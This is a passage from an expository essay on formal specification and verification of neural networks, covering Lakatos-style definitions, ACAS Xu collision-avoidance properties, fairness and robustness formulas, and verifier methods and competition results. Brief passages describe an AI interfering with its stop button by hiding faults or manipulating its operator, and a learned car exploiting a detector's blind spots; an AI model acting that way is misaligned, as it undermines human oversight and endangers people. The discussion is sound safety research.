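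### Definitions that change under counterexamples

The trouble with formal statements fits the philosophy of mathematics of Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes as anti-formalist. In what he called a "Euclidean" theory, nobody doubts the axioms, and proofs show that the theorems are true because the axioms are. In a "quasi-empirical" theory, somebody may find an unacceptable consequence, and an axiom or definition then has to change. Lakatos thought that mathematics was much closer to being quasi-empirical than its textbooks suggest.

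Lakatos's best-known example is Euler's formula for polyhedra, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A cube with a smaller cube-shaped cavity inside it has twice as many of each, which gives 4. Either the formula is false or the hollow cube isn't a polyhedron, and mathematicians tried both answers. The formula took almost two hundred years to reach a stable form, according to *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979), which cites Lakatos. Paulson thinks the lesson is more about how hard it is to get definitions right than about how hard it is to get proofs right.

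A safety specification is quasi-empirical in this sense. The kernel checks that the consequences follow from the specification, but people trust the specification itself only after looking at those consequences. A system that meets its specification and does something plainly dangerous is a counterexample to the specification, much as the hollow cube was to Euler's formula. Mathematicians could spend two centuries on the hollow cube because it harmed no one, but a counterexample to a safety specification can hurt people.

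De Millo and colleagues argued against the formal verification of programs, which they predicted was "bound to fail". In their view, a proof convinces mathematicians only after colleagues have read, retold, generalised and used it, and nobody would do that with a long formal proof about a program. They also objected that many real programs are too complicated to specify. An important theorem usually has a short statement, but the specification of a payroll program would have to include the tax rules and could grow as long as the program itself. A reader would then be about as likely to miss a mistake in the specification as in the code.

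The prediction about social processes looks weak now. In *Social processes, program verification and all that*, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) agreed that people develop proofs and programs socially, but argued that formal verification can help them do it. When Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, dozens of people compiled it within a day. Few of them can have read much of the proof, and they didn't need to. The objection about specifications has lasted better, because checking a proof by machine doesn't shorten its statement. De Millo and colleagues open with the logician J. Barkley Rosser asking how anyone could show that a precise definition matches a vague intuition. No formal proof can show this, because the intuition isn't formal.

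### Ways of checking a specification

People can still collect evidence that the formal statement matches what was meant, most obviously by reading it. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) estimates that just ten hours of class time was enough for him to check confidently that AI had formalised his own papers correctly. But he already knew what those papers were meant to say, and somebody reading 5,600 lines of unfamiliar definitions does not have that advantage.

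Good organisation can reduce how much a reviewer has to read. Rute has called for challenge files, which contain only the statement to be proved and import nothing outside Mathlib. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that volunteers put the hypothesis in such a file, and that Comparator and a second, independent tool then confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly that statement.

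A second method is to prove facts that should follow from the definitions. Paulson recommends proving both positive and negative facts. If a definition of "group" is right, one should be able to prove that certain structures are groups and that certain others are not. The Lean community blog's *Definitions in the liquid tensor experiment* describes a large example. The experiment formalised a recent theorem stating that certain objects, called Ext groups, are zero. If someone had defined every Ext group as zero, the theorem would have been trivial. The team therefore added a folder of short checks on the definitions, written so that mathematicians with little experience of Lean could read them.

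No wrong definition of the real numbers could pass those checks, because they prove that Lean's real numbers form an ordered field without gaps and that any two such fields have the same structure, with only one way to match their elements that preserves it. Most concepts have no theorem of this kind, so checking a list of expected consequences can only make a mistake less likely. The list also comes from someone's understanding of the concept, so it will probably omit whatever that person has overlooked.

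Trying concrete cases takes less work than a proof. Setting n = 3 and every other variable to 0 in the faulty Fermat statement exposes the mistake. The version with `x < 0` needs a different test, such as looking for one example that meets all the conditions. Engineers could test a safety specification on recorded runs. A run that ended in a crash should violate the specification, and a run that everyone considers safe should satisfy it.

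Another way to check a formal statement is to change or remove its clauses one at a time and see what each rules out. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* does this for Alpöge's release, which also proves a version of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the Riemann zeta function. Two of the statements contain a strict inequality that excludes genuine zeros with real part exactly 0, so weakening "greater than" to "at least" would make those statements false. If deleting a clause has no effect, the clause may not mean what its author thought.

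Independent restatement is more demanding. Two people write the same specification separately and then prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent. If the proof fails, at least one version is wrong or the informal description was ambiguous. If it succeeds, an error by only one of them is unlikely, but both may have misunderstood the description in the same way.

A second AI can also act as a reviewer, with mixed results. In February 2026 Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, noticed that something was wrong with an AI-written definition in algebra and had a different AI review it. The reviewer found that, under the definition, multiplying invertible matrices would give the same result in any order, which is false for matrices larger than 1 × 1. Once Bastounis and colleagues had told ChatGPT which lemma to examine, it found the discrepancy between m + 4 and m + 5 derivatives in under four minutes.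 But AI review also passed Meta's textbooks. Such review seems useful for finding mistakes, but much less useful as evidence that there are none.

### Definitions tested by use

The Riemann hypothesis was easy to check partly because its statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it before there was a proof. Taylor says the library has over two million lines of carefully curated code. The statements about Dirichlet L-functions were Alpöge's own, so readers had to check those from scratch. A mistake in a reviewed definition that many people reuse affects everything built on it, but wide use is also the best way to find such a mistake. If Mathlib defined prime numbers incorrectly, for example, people would soon notice that they couldn't prove well-known theorems about primes.

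AI safety has very little of this. Researchers who want to prove something about a learned system often have to write their own definitions, and few other people will ever build on them. More time and a shared library would help, but the objects being defined also differ from mathematical ones. Paulson recalls the schoolroom in Dickens's *Hard Times* where a boy defines a horse as a four-legged grass-eater with forty teeth. He observes that a pentagon is whatever its definition makes it, whereas horses exist whether or not anyone defines them, so the boy has only described a horse, and his description may be inaccurate. Pedestrians, too, exist independently of any definition. If a formal definition of "pedestrian" leaves out people in wheelchairs, no established theorem about pedestrians will become unprovable and reveal the mistake.

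## Which AI safety properties can be specified in advance

How much of a safety property engineers can specify before they have a system to test depends mainly on what the property involves. The limit on the motor command in the earlier two-neuron example involves only one input number and one output number, so anyone can write it down without having to define something like a pedestrian. Other properties involve a second run of the network, a model of its surroundings, or human concepts such as honesty and harm.

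### Inputs and outputs

Let f(x) be the output of a network f for an input x, which is usually a long list of numbers. The simplest specifications bound the output over a range of inputs:

for every x with a ≤ x ≤ b, f(x) ≤ c

Collins Aerospace has a network that estimates from sensor readings how much longer an aircraft component will last. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on an annual contest between verifiers that uses this network as a test case. Some of its specifications require the estimate to stay within a given range whenever the readings do. Others require robustness, so that small changes to a recorded set of readings hardly change the estimate. There are also monotonicity properties. If x₀ is a recorded reading, and higher readings mean more wear, then a higher reading should never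 lengthen the estimated life:

for every x ≥ x₀, f(x) ≤ f(x₀)

For a network that sorts its inputs into categories, robustness means that the label stays the same. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, argue that research still centres on this property. They define local robustness at an input x₀ as follows:

for every x′, if ‖x₀ − x′‖ ≤ ε then f(x′) = f(x₀)

The double bars stand for the distance between two inputs. For images, researchers often measure it as the largest change in any one pixel. If brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white and ε is 0.3, the network must give the same label to every image that differs from x₀ by at most 0.3 in each pixel.

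Now compare the requirement that a network recognise every stop sign:

for every x, if x shows a stop sign then f(x) = "stop sign"

The logic is no more complicated, but nobody knows how to write "x shows a stop sign" as a formula about pixels. Local robustness avoids this problem by starting from an example image and requiring the network to give nearby images the same label. It doesn't require that label to be right, so a network that mistakes a particular stop sign for a speed limit sign, and makes the same mistake on every nearby image, is locally robust there.

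Pixel distance is also a poor measure of how different two images look to people. Moving a photograph of a sign sideways by one pixel can turn a dark pixel at the edge of a letter white. That change is much larger than 0.3, so the guarantee does not cover the moved photograph, although hardly anyone would notice the move. Choosing a larger ε doesn't solve this. A uniform mid-grey image is within 0.5 of every possible image, so an ε of 0.5 would require it to have the same label as both a stop sign and a speed limit sign.

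The contest includes 45 traffic-sign specifications, which cover three networks, three test images for each network, and pixel changes of up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 for each image. One of the networks, trained on German signs, labels 96% of German test signs correctly but only 81.5% of Chinese signs from the categories the two countries share. Proofs about pixel changes to a few German images would not have revealed that drop.

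### Two runs compared

Fairness properties compare what a network does with two different inputs. Suppose feature i of a loan application is the applicant's sex. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, state the property that the network is insensitive to it:

for every x and x′ that differ only in feature i, f(x) = f(x′)

A fairness property can require a network to give the same answer to any two applicants who differ only in sex. A pair who get different answers is a counterexample. The property covers all possible applicants, including people who have never applied. It compares two runs of the same network, which the contest's standard specification language could not refer to until version 2.0, released in 2026.

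The same kind of formula can compare two networks. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives the example of replacing a large network f₁ with a smaller one f₂ and requiring that f₁(x) = f₂(x) for every x in some set. This specification treats the large network's outputs as correct, so the small network must reproduce any mistakes the large one makes on that set.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) deals with global robustness, which extends robustness from one chosen input to all of them. Putting "for every x₀" in front of the local formula would ask too much. If a classifier uses two labels on a continuous range of inputs, there is a boundary between them, and one can find two inputs on opposite sides of it that are as close together as one likes. Only a classifier that gave everything the same label would pass. Katz, Barrett and colleagues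 (2017), in *Reluplex*, ask for something weaker, that nearby inputs get nearby scores:

for every x and x′, if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ δ then each output score changes by at most ε

They could prove this only for small networks, because the verifier has to handle two copies of the network and the whole range of inputs.

Fairness is difficult to specify because it depends on which people count as similar. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) describes individual fairness as giving similar treatment to similar individuals. The formula above counts two people as similar only if they match on everything except the protected attribute. A network could therefore satisfy the formula by ignoring an applicant's recorded sex, even if it inferred sex from occupation and shopping history. A network that rejects everybody would also satisfy it. To exclude the first network, somebody has to decide which differences between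 applicants are legitimate grounds for a decision, and people disagree about that for reasons unrelated to mathematics.

### Collision avoidance as a worked example

Some of the best-known specifications for neural networks concern ACAS Xu, a system under development that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. It originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers built a prototype that replaced the table with 45 small networks totaling less than 3 megabytes.

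Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and takes five inputs: the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction θ of the intruder, the intruder's heading ψ relative to the aircraft's own, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The network scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", which means carry on, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advice with the lowest score. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks runs.

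Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. One requires that the advice is never "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and coming closer. In numbers, with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, the condition is:

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, own speed ≥ 980, intruder's speed ≥ 960

Whenever it holds, the score for "clear of conflict" must not be the lowest of the five. Their verifier, Reluplex, established this for all 42 networks on which they tested it, in just under eight hours. (Reluplex rounds its arithmetic, which they acknowledge means that its answers are not guaranteed to be sound.) The results for all ten properties were mixed:

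| Situation | Required advice | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder | Score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | 45 | Held for 41, timed out on 4 |
| 2. Distant, much slower intruder | "Clear of conflict" does not score worst | 36 | Held for 1, failed for 35 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead, approaching | Not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held for all |
| 4. Slower intruder straight ahead, flying the same way | Not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held for all |
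| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 | Held |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away | "Clear of conflict" | 1 | Held |
| 7. Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previous advice weak left | "Clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | Failed |
| 9. Intruder nearby, previous advice weak right | Strong left | 1 | Held |
| 10. Intruder far away | "Clear of conflict" | 1 | Held |

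Property 3 is a good specification in that every term in it is measurable, a pilot could read it and object to it, and it covers infinitely many encounters. Somebody should still read it, because the turn it requires would come too late to prevent a near mid-air collision, which for two aircraft at the same altitude means coming within 500 feet of each other. At those speeds the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn of 3 degrees per second moves an aircraft sideways by about 22 feet.

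The condition on the heading also has a gap. Relative headings run from −π to π, and both ends mean the intruder is flying in exactly the opposite direction. The condition ψ ≥ 3.10 includes headings up to 2.4 degrees to one side of that direction but leaves out the matching headings on the other side, just above −π. Neither oddity makes the result wrong.

### The network in its surroundings

None of the ten properties states that the aircraft will not collide. Whether they do depends on a whole sequence of advice and on how the aircraft respond to it, so a formula for this has to include a model of their motion. Let s₀ be the state at the start, meaning the positions, headings and speeds of both aircraft, and let sₜ be the state after t steps. Let E be the model that gives the next state from the current state and the network's output:

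sₜ₊₁ = E(sₜ, f(sₜ))

The safety property is then that the system never enters a set U of unsafe states:

for every permitted s₀ and every t, sₜ is not in U

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) examined one such property, that the aircraft never enters a near mid-air collision. They made the networks' task easier by assuming perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. Within a minute, their program found encounters that ended in a near mid-air collision. In one, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turned it back into that path.

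Random testing would probably have missed many such cases. When Bak and Tran simulated encounters in which the aircraft were losing vertical separation, they found an average of only 0.07 near collisions per 1.5 million runs. They proved safety for a modified system that rounds the aircraft's state to a grid before each use of a network, but only if the aircraft's own speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. In another collision they found, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the end, just as the direction to the intruder jumped from −π to π. They suspect that this jump caused the collision. The same kind of break in the scale of angles leaves the gap in property 3.

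A property of this third kind is closer to what people want from a collision-avoidance system, and it is still definable. The difficult part is specifying the model E. A faster intruder that chases the aircraft can always cause a collision, so no controller satisfies the property without some assumption about how the intruder behaves. It is easy to specify that an intruder flies straight, but much harder to specify how people behave on a busy street. Once a model exists, engineers can split the proof in two, as Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) do in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*. One part shows that the network satisfies some input–output property, and the other shows that any controller with that property keeps the whole system safe.

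### Honesty, harm and correction

The properties that people most want from a capable general-purpose AI mention things for which there is no accepted formula at all.

Honesty is hard to specify formally. "Never state anything false" would require a formula that separates true sentences from false ones, and an honest mistake would violate it. "Never state anything that you do not believe" is closer to the ordinary meaning of honesty, but it requires a definition of what a network believes in terms of its weights and the numbers it computes. Harmlessness is hard to specify because it depends on the reader. The lethal dose of a painkiller is useful to a nurse and dangerous to someone in despair, so no list of forbidden outputs can capture harmlessness. The formula would have to include who is reading and what they will do next, so E would have to be a model of people.

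Acceptance of correction is partly definable. For a robot with a stop button, one can require that the motors receive no power while the button is down:

for every x, if stop = 1 then f(x, stop) = 0

The requirement that a robot stop when its operator presses a button is an ordinary input–output property, and a few lines of conventional code placed after the network could guarantee it. But people who want an AI to accept correction also want it not to interfere with the decision to press the button, for example by hiding a fault or talking the operator out of pressing it. Suppose the robot is holding a heavy load and warns the operator that stopping now would drop the load. The operator would want that warning if it is true. A formula would have to distinguish the warning from manipulation, although either can lead the operator not to press the button.

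Researchers have tried to express part of one honesty requirement in a form that a verifier can check. According to Ladner and colleagues, EU legislation requires a chatbot to disclose that it isn't human when a user asks. The chatbot must first recognise the question, and one set of specifications in the contest concerns a small classifier for this task. The researchers took each example of the question from a collection and generated variations with the same meaning, some by changing characters or words and others by having a language model rephrase the sentence. They turned each variation into an embedding, a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained all the embeddings for one question. The specification requires the classifier to give the right label at every point in the box.

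That is a formula a verifier can handle, but it differs greatly from the legal requirement. A user may ask the question in words whose embedding is outside every box. A box may also contain the embedding of a sentence that means something else, which the classifier would have to mislabel to pass verification. And recognising the question doesn't ensure that the chatbot answers it truthfully. The designers suggest, more modestly, that such classifiers could act as filters in a larger system.

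### Learning where nobody can write the rule

These examples point to a general argument against relying on formal specifications for learned systems, which is that a full specification is missing where learning is most useful. Engineers train networks to recognise stop signs and pedestrians because nobody can write down a rule for identifying them. Xie and colleagues argue that if somebody could, machine learning would be unnecessary, since one could build a detector from the rule. Bollig makes the same point about telling cats from dogs.

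The argument is convincing for perception and language, but not for everything people use networks for. It assumes that anyone who can specify a task can also program it, which is often false. Another network in the contest predicts how to run an electricity grid. The correct answer is the solution to a well-defined optimisation problem, with equations for the power flows and known limits on voltages, generators and transmission lines. A network can be useful because it approximates that solution quickly, and a verifier can check how badly its answer could ever violate the limits.

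Proving theorems is similar, since the kernel of a proof assistant can check a proof that nobody knew how to find. ACAS Xu is an exception too, because its networks replaced a table that already contained the desired advice, in order to save memory. Its success is therefore little evidence that similar specifications exist for a network that drives a car from camera images or answers medical questions.

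So the lack of a specification is a serious problem mainly when success depends on what an image shows or what a sentence means. Defenders of formal methods have several replies for these cases.

### Simpler and partial specifications

One reply is that staying safe can be easier to define than doing the job well. A car maker that can't define a pedestrian can still require the car to keep 2 metres away from every solid object, which covers wheelchairs, prams and fallen trees without naming them. This rule reduces performance somewhat, because the car will also stop for an empty cardboard box, but that may be acceptable.

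The reply works well if a sensor measures the distance directly. If a network estimates it from camera images, the proof must also establish that the estimate is always close to the real distance, a property that again depends on what an image shows. For a chatbot, it is even harder to find a substitute for distance, because no instrument measures whether an answer is harmless.

A partial specification has some value even when it leaves out most of the task. A proof of property 3 rules out every failure of one type, including failures no tester would have thought to try. But the failures that are easiest to specify may not be the ones that cause accidents. The ACAS Xu networks satisfied property 3 and still steered aircraft into collisions. A partial proof could even make people less careful, because a buyer who hears that a network has been "formally verified" may not ask which property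 the verifier checked.

Engineers can also start with a rough specification and revise it when they find a counterexample. Katz and colleagues did something like this when property 2 failed for 35 of 36 networks. They later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. Property 8 also failed, but they blamed the network and planned to retrain it. They had a good reason to treat the cases differently, since the network's advice in the property 8 counterexample did not match the original table. Without a table, somebody has to decide each time whether the system or the specification is at fault, and there will be pressure to excuse a system that is otherwise ready to sell.

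Revision also depends on getting useful counterexamples. Xie and colleagues point out that when a property covers all possible inputs, the counterexamples are often unlike any input the network would receive in practice. A verifier might report that a stop-sign detector fails on an image that looks like static, which tells an engineer little. Engineers would prefer a property restricted to realistic images, but "realistic" is as hard to define as "stop sign", so the most informative counterexamples may come from accidents.

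### A second network as the specification

Xie and colleagues propose to fill the gap with another learned model. They would train a second network g to detect stop signs and then verify the following property of the network f that controls the car:

for every image x, if g(x) = "yes" then f(x) = "decelerate"

This is a precise statement about two networks, and existing verifiers can be adapted to check it. They recommend training g on different data, and preferably giving it a different design, to avoid shared errors. They suggest that regulators or inspection bodies might one day supply such reference networks.

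A proof that this property holds for every image would show that the car fails to slow down for a stop sign only when g fails to detect the sign. The car would therefore miss stop signs at most as often as g does, on any road and in any weather. That is useful, but people can find out how often g misses stop signs only by testing, so the proof replaces a question about f with the same question about g. In the extreme case, if g never answers "yes", the property is true of every controller.

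A simpler way to get the same guarantee is to run g in the car and brake whenever it outputs "yes". The property then holds by construction, so nothing about f needs to be proved. A proof would still help if g were too large or too slow to run on board, although large networks are also harder to verify.

A specification can use a learned model to define which inputs it covers, rather than which answer is correct. In one of the contest's tasks, a generator network produces slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the verifier checks that a classifier labels all of them correctly. Slanting a digit changes many pixels by a lot, so no reasonable limit on pixel changes would include these versions. In another task, a generator produces road images with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the verifier checks that a second network, given the image, outputs roughly that distance.

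These specifications come closer to real-life changes, but they cover only the images the generator can produce. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) takes this approach and acknowledges that the quality of the guarantee depends on that of the network in the specification. It still describes the gap between formal specifications and real changes in data as a crucial open problem.

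### When a system is optimised against the specification

All of these substitutes are proxies, things that engineers can measure or define and that usually accompany what they want. A proxy that is reliable for inspecting a system can become much less reliable when engineers also use it to train or select one.

Choosing the system with the highest test score helps, but it selects partly for errors in the test. Suppose each candidate system has a true safety level U and receives the score V = U + E, where E is the test's error. If U and E are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, a system that scores 10 points above average is, on average, only 5 points safer than average. The other 5 points are error. If the errors are usually small but occasionally enormous, the highest scores come almost entirely from error, and the systems that earn them are hardly safer than average.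 Such errors are a real possibility when the test is itself a neural network, since a tiny change to an input can sometimes change a network's output completely.

A proved property differs from a score because no amount of optimisation can produce an exception to it, as long as the proof and its assumptions are correct. Optimisation can still exploit whatever the property leaves open. Suppose a car learns from experience, with a reward for short journeys and a proved guarantee that it brakes whenever g detects a stop sign. If g tends to miss signs that a lorry partly hides, the car may learn to follow lorries closely as it approaches a junction. It would then run more stop signs than a car that had never been rewarded for speed, without ever violating the specification. Earlier tests would underestimate g's miss rate, because the car's learned behaviour would put g in harder conditions more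 often.

Training a system on a specification also makes a proof of that specification weaker evidence about how the system behaves outside it. The designers of the chatbot classifier trained it with a procedure that searches the boxes for points the classifier gets wrong and corrects those errors. This is a sensible way to make more of the boxes pass, and each proof is still valid. If the classifier had passed without such training, that would have been some evidence that it had learned to recognise the question in general, including in wordings outside the boxes. Passing after training on the boxes is much weaker evidence of that.

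## How a property of a neural network is proved

Once somebody has written a specification, a verifier has to settle it for infinitely many inputs in a finite time. A very small network is enough to show the main ways of doing this. It has one input x, which can be any number from −1 to 1, and two neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x)
h₂ = ReLU(−x)
y = h₁ + h₂

As in the earlier two-neuron network, h₁ and h₂ are never both positive. The output y is the distance of x from zero, so the specification y ≤ 1 holds. The bound is tight because y equals 1 at both ends of the range.

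### Three attempts at the same proof

The method that needs the least computation finds the lowest and highest value of each neuron separately. It fails here, as it did for the earlier network. Since h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, the method proves only that y ≤ 2.

A better method bounds each neuron by a formula in x instead of a number. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(x) is flat as far as zero and then rises to 1. A straight line drawn from its left end to its right end never passes below it, so

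ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2.

Adding the two gives y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1. The terms in x cancel, and the proof succeeds.

The third method splits the problem into cases, as the proof for the earlier network did. Here y = x if x is at least 0, and y = −x otherwise, so y cannot exceed 1 in either case. This method is exact, but it takes two calculations instead of one.

### Bound propagation

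The second method extends to networks with many layers. Suppose a verifier knows that the input z of some neuron lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the neuron passes z on unchanged, and if u is at most 0, it outputs zero. In the remaining case the neuron is undecided, and the verifier uses two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1

The verifier starts at the output, which is a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons, and replaces each neuron by its upper or lower line. This gives a formula in terms of the previous layer's neurons. The verifier repeats the step back to the first layer and obtains a linear formula in the network's inputs, whose largest value is easy to find. CROWN is the best-known method of this kind. It needs only calculations similar to those used to run the network, so it works well on graphics processors.

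Whether a proof succeeds can depend on α. To show that y is never negative, a verifier needs lower lines for both neurons. With α = 1 for h₁ and α = 0 for h₂, it gets y ≥ x, which shows only that y ≥ −1. With α = 1/2 for both, the terms in x cancel, leaving y ≥ 0. CROWN sets the slopes by a simple rule, and a refinement called α-CROWN searches for good ones.

Even the best slopes are sometimes not enough. Take a different output of x:

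v = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

The function v is 0 for negative x, rises to 1/2 at x = 1/2, and falls back to 0 at x = 1, so v ≤ 1/2. But the linear bounds give only v ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α(2x − 1), and the best choice, α = 1/4, gives v ≤ 3/4. A verifier limited to such bounds is sound, but it is incomplete because it cannot prove that v ≤ 1/2.

The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that methods of this kind can make "stupid mistakes due to severe overapproximations" but work well in practice. These methods are also improving. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports bounds tight enough that its method outperforms, on some benchmarks, strong verifiers that also split the problem into cases.

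### Constraint solving

Another approach is to search for a counterexample and show that none exists. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues applied to the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, works this way. For the network with output y, a counterexample would have to satisfy four constraints:

−1 ≤ x ≤ 1, h₁ + h₂ > 1, h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x)

The first two are linear, and computers can solve large systems of linear constraints efficiently. Reluplex therefore begins by enforcing the ReLU constraints only loosely. It might find x = 0, h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 1. Since h₁ should be 0, Reluplex changes it, and then another value needs correcting. If a neuron keeps needing correction, Reluplex considers its two cases separately. When x ≥ 0, the constraints become h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and x > 1, which contradicts x ≤ 1. The case x < 0 leads to a similar contradiction, so there is no counterexample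 and y ≤ 1 holds.

This approach is complete for ReLU networks but slow on large ones. Its best-known successor is Marabou, which came third in the 2024 edition of VNN-COMP, the annual contest between verifiers. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, by Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), notes a problem with Marabou's answers on vision transformers, which are image classifiers with the same basic design as language models. Marabou passed the constraints for those networks to Gurobi, a general-purpose optimiser, which could report that no solution existed where the organisers expected counterexamples.

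### Branch and bound

Most current verifiers combine the two ideas, according to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026). They first try to prove the property with bounds that are quick to compute. If that fails, they split the problem in two and try again on each part, until they have proved every part or found a counterexample.

One split, on the sign of x, is enough to prove v ≤ 1/2. If x < 0, both neurons output 0, so v = 0. If x ≥ 0, the first neuron outputs x, so v ≤ x − α(2x − 1). Setting α = 1/2 makes the right-hand side 1/2. This bound is tight enough that the verifier doesn't need to split on the second neuron.

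A verifier can split the range of an input or fix an undecided neuron as active or inactive. Splitting inputs suits networks like those of ACAS Xu, which have only five inputs. A network that classifies colour images of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving the range of each would produce 2³⁰⁷² parts, so verifiers of image classifiers usually fix neurons instead.

When a verifier splits on a neuron deep in the network, the condition that the neuron's input is at least 0 rules out some of the network's inputs, but the rest seldom form a simple box of ranges, which is what bound propagation works with. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains how the method β-CROWN includes the condition in the bounds instead. Suppose that y ≥ x in the case x ≥ 0, but the bound on y is still computed over every x from −1 to 1. This gives only y ≥ −1. Since x isn't negative in this case, y ≥ x − βx is also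 true for any β ≥ 0, and setting β = 1 gives y ≥ 0. β-CROWN searches for good values of both α and β.

Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks, but nobody can predict how long it will take. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes the tree of cases as growing exponentially. Verifiers tighten the bounds after each split to limit this growth. In practice, a verifier that reaches its time limit stops and returns "unknown".

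### Why the worst case is so expensive

Each undecided neuron is either active or inactive, so n of them can produce 2ⁿ cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, which can produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers succeed on these networks because bounds decide many of the neurons at once and eliminate most combinations of the others.

Probably no method can always avoid the explosion. Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to determine whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a linear specification. A supposed counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network on it, but a method that always found counterexamples quickly would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems, for which researchers have found none in decades of trying.

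One of those is satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. A ReLU network can encode it. Let each variable be an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause "a or b or not c", add the neuron

ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

This neuron outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true, so the sum of all such neurons counts the false clauses. The specification must also exclude inputs such as 0.5. The function v from above can do this because, on the interval from 0 to 1, it is zero only at the endpoints. A verifier that could quickly settle every question about such networks could therefore quickly solve every satisfiability problem.

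This result concerns worst cases. The 2026 contest included 100 networks that encode random formulas with up to 100 variables, and Ladner and colleagues report that four verifiers answered correctly on all of them.

### Is verification impossible in principle?

A stronger objection is that no algorithm could verify AI systems, even with unlimited time. Turing proved that no algorithm solves the halting problem in general, and Rice's theorem extends his result to every nontrivial property of the function a program computes. If an AI system is a program and safety is a nontrivial property of its behaviour, it seems to follow that no verifier can determine whether the system is safe.

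Turing's and Rice's theorems do not rule out a method that always decides whether a fixed ReLU network meets a linear specification. The theorems concern a single method that must work for all programs, including those that might run forever, whereas a network with a fixed number of layers performs the same finite list of operations on every input and then stops. Once a verifier has fixed each neuron as active or inactive, the output is a linear function of the inputs, and a computer can determine exactly whether any permitted input violates the specification. A network with n ReLU neurons has at most 2ⁿ such cases, so checking them all eventually gives the right answer. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the French verifier PyRAT as always reaching a true or false answer on ReLU networks, given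 enough time.

A recurrent network feeds its results back in as inputs and can keep running without limit. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in the 1990s that, with exact arithmetic, such a network can simulate any computer program, so no algorithm can determine for every recurrent network whether it will ever reach a given state. This obstacle disappears if the number of steps is limited, because the network can then be copied once for each step to form a larger network with a fixed number of layers. A language model also runs in a loop, taking its own earlier output as input. Limiting the length of the text makes the number of possible texts finite, but that number grows exponentially with the length.

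Rice's theorem also doesn't rule out proofs about a particular program, such as the one about the compression library zlib. For ordinary image classifiers and controllers, the practical obstacle is therefore running time rather than undecidability.

### What verifiers could do in 2026

VNN-COMP is the best public measure of that obstacle. Its 2026 regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit. Six further benchmarks formed an extended track with 245 instances. Time limits ranged from 20 seconds to about an hour. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, and a wrong answer cost 150. Ladner and colleagues give these results for the regular track, shown here for six of the 13 verifiers:

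| Verifier | Instances solved | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 (94%) | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 (92%) | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 (79%) | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 (78%) | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 (46%) | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| SobolBox | 559 (17%) | 204 | 355 | 2 |

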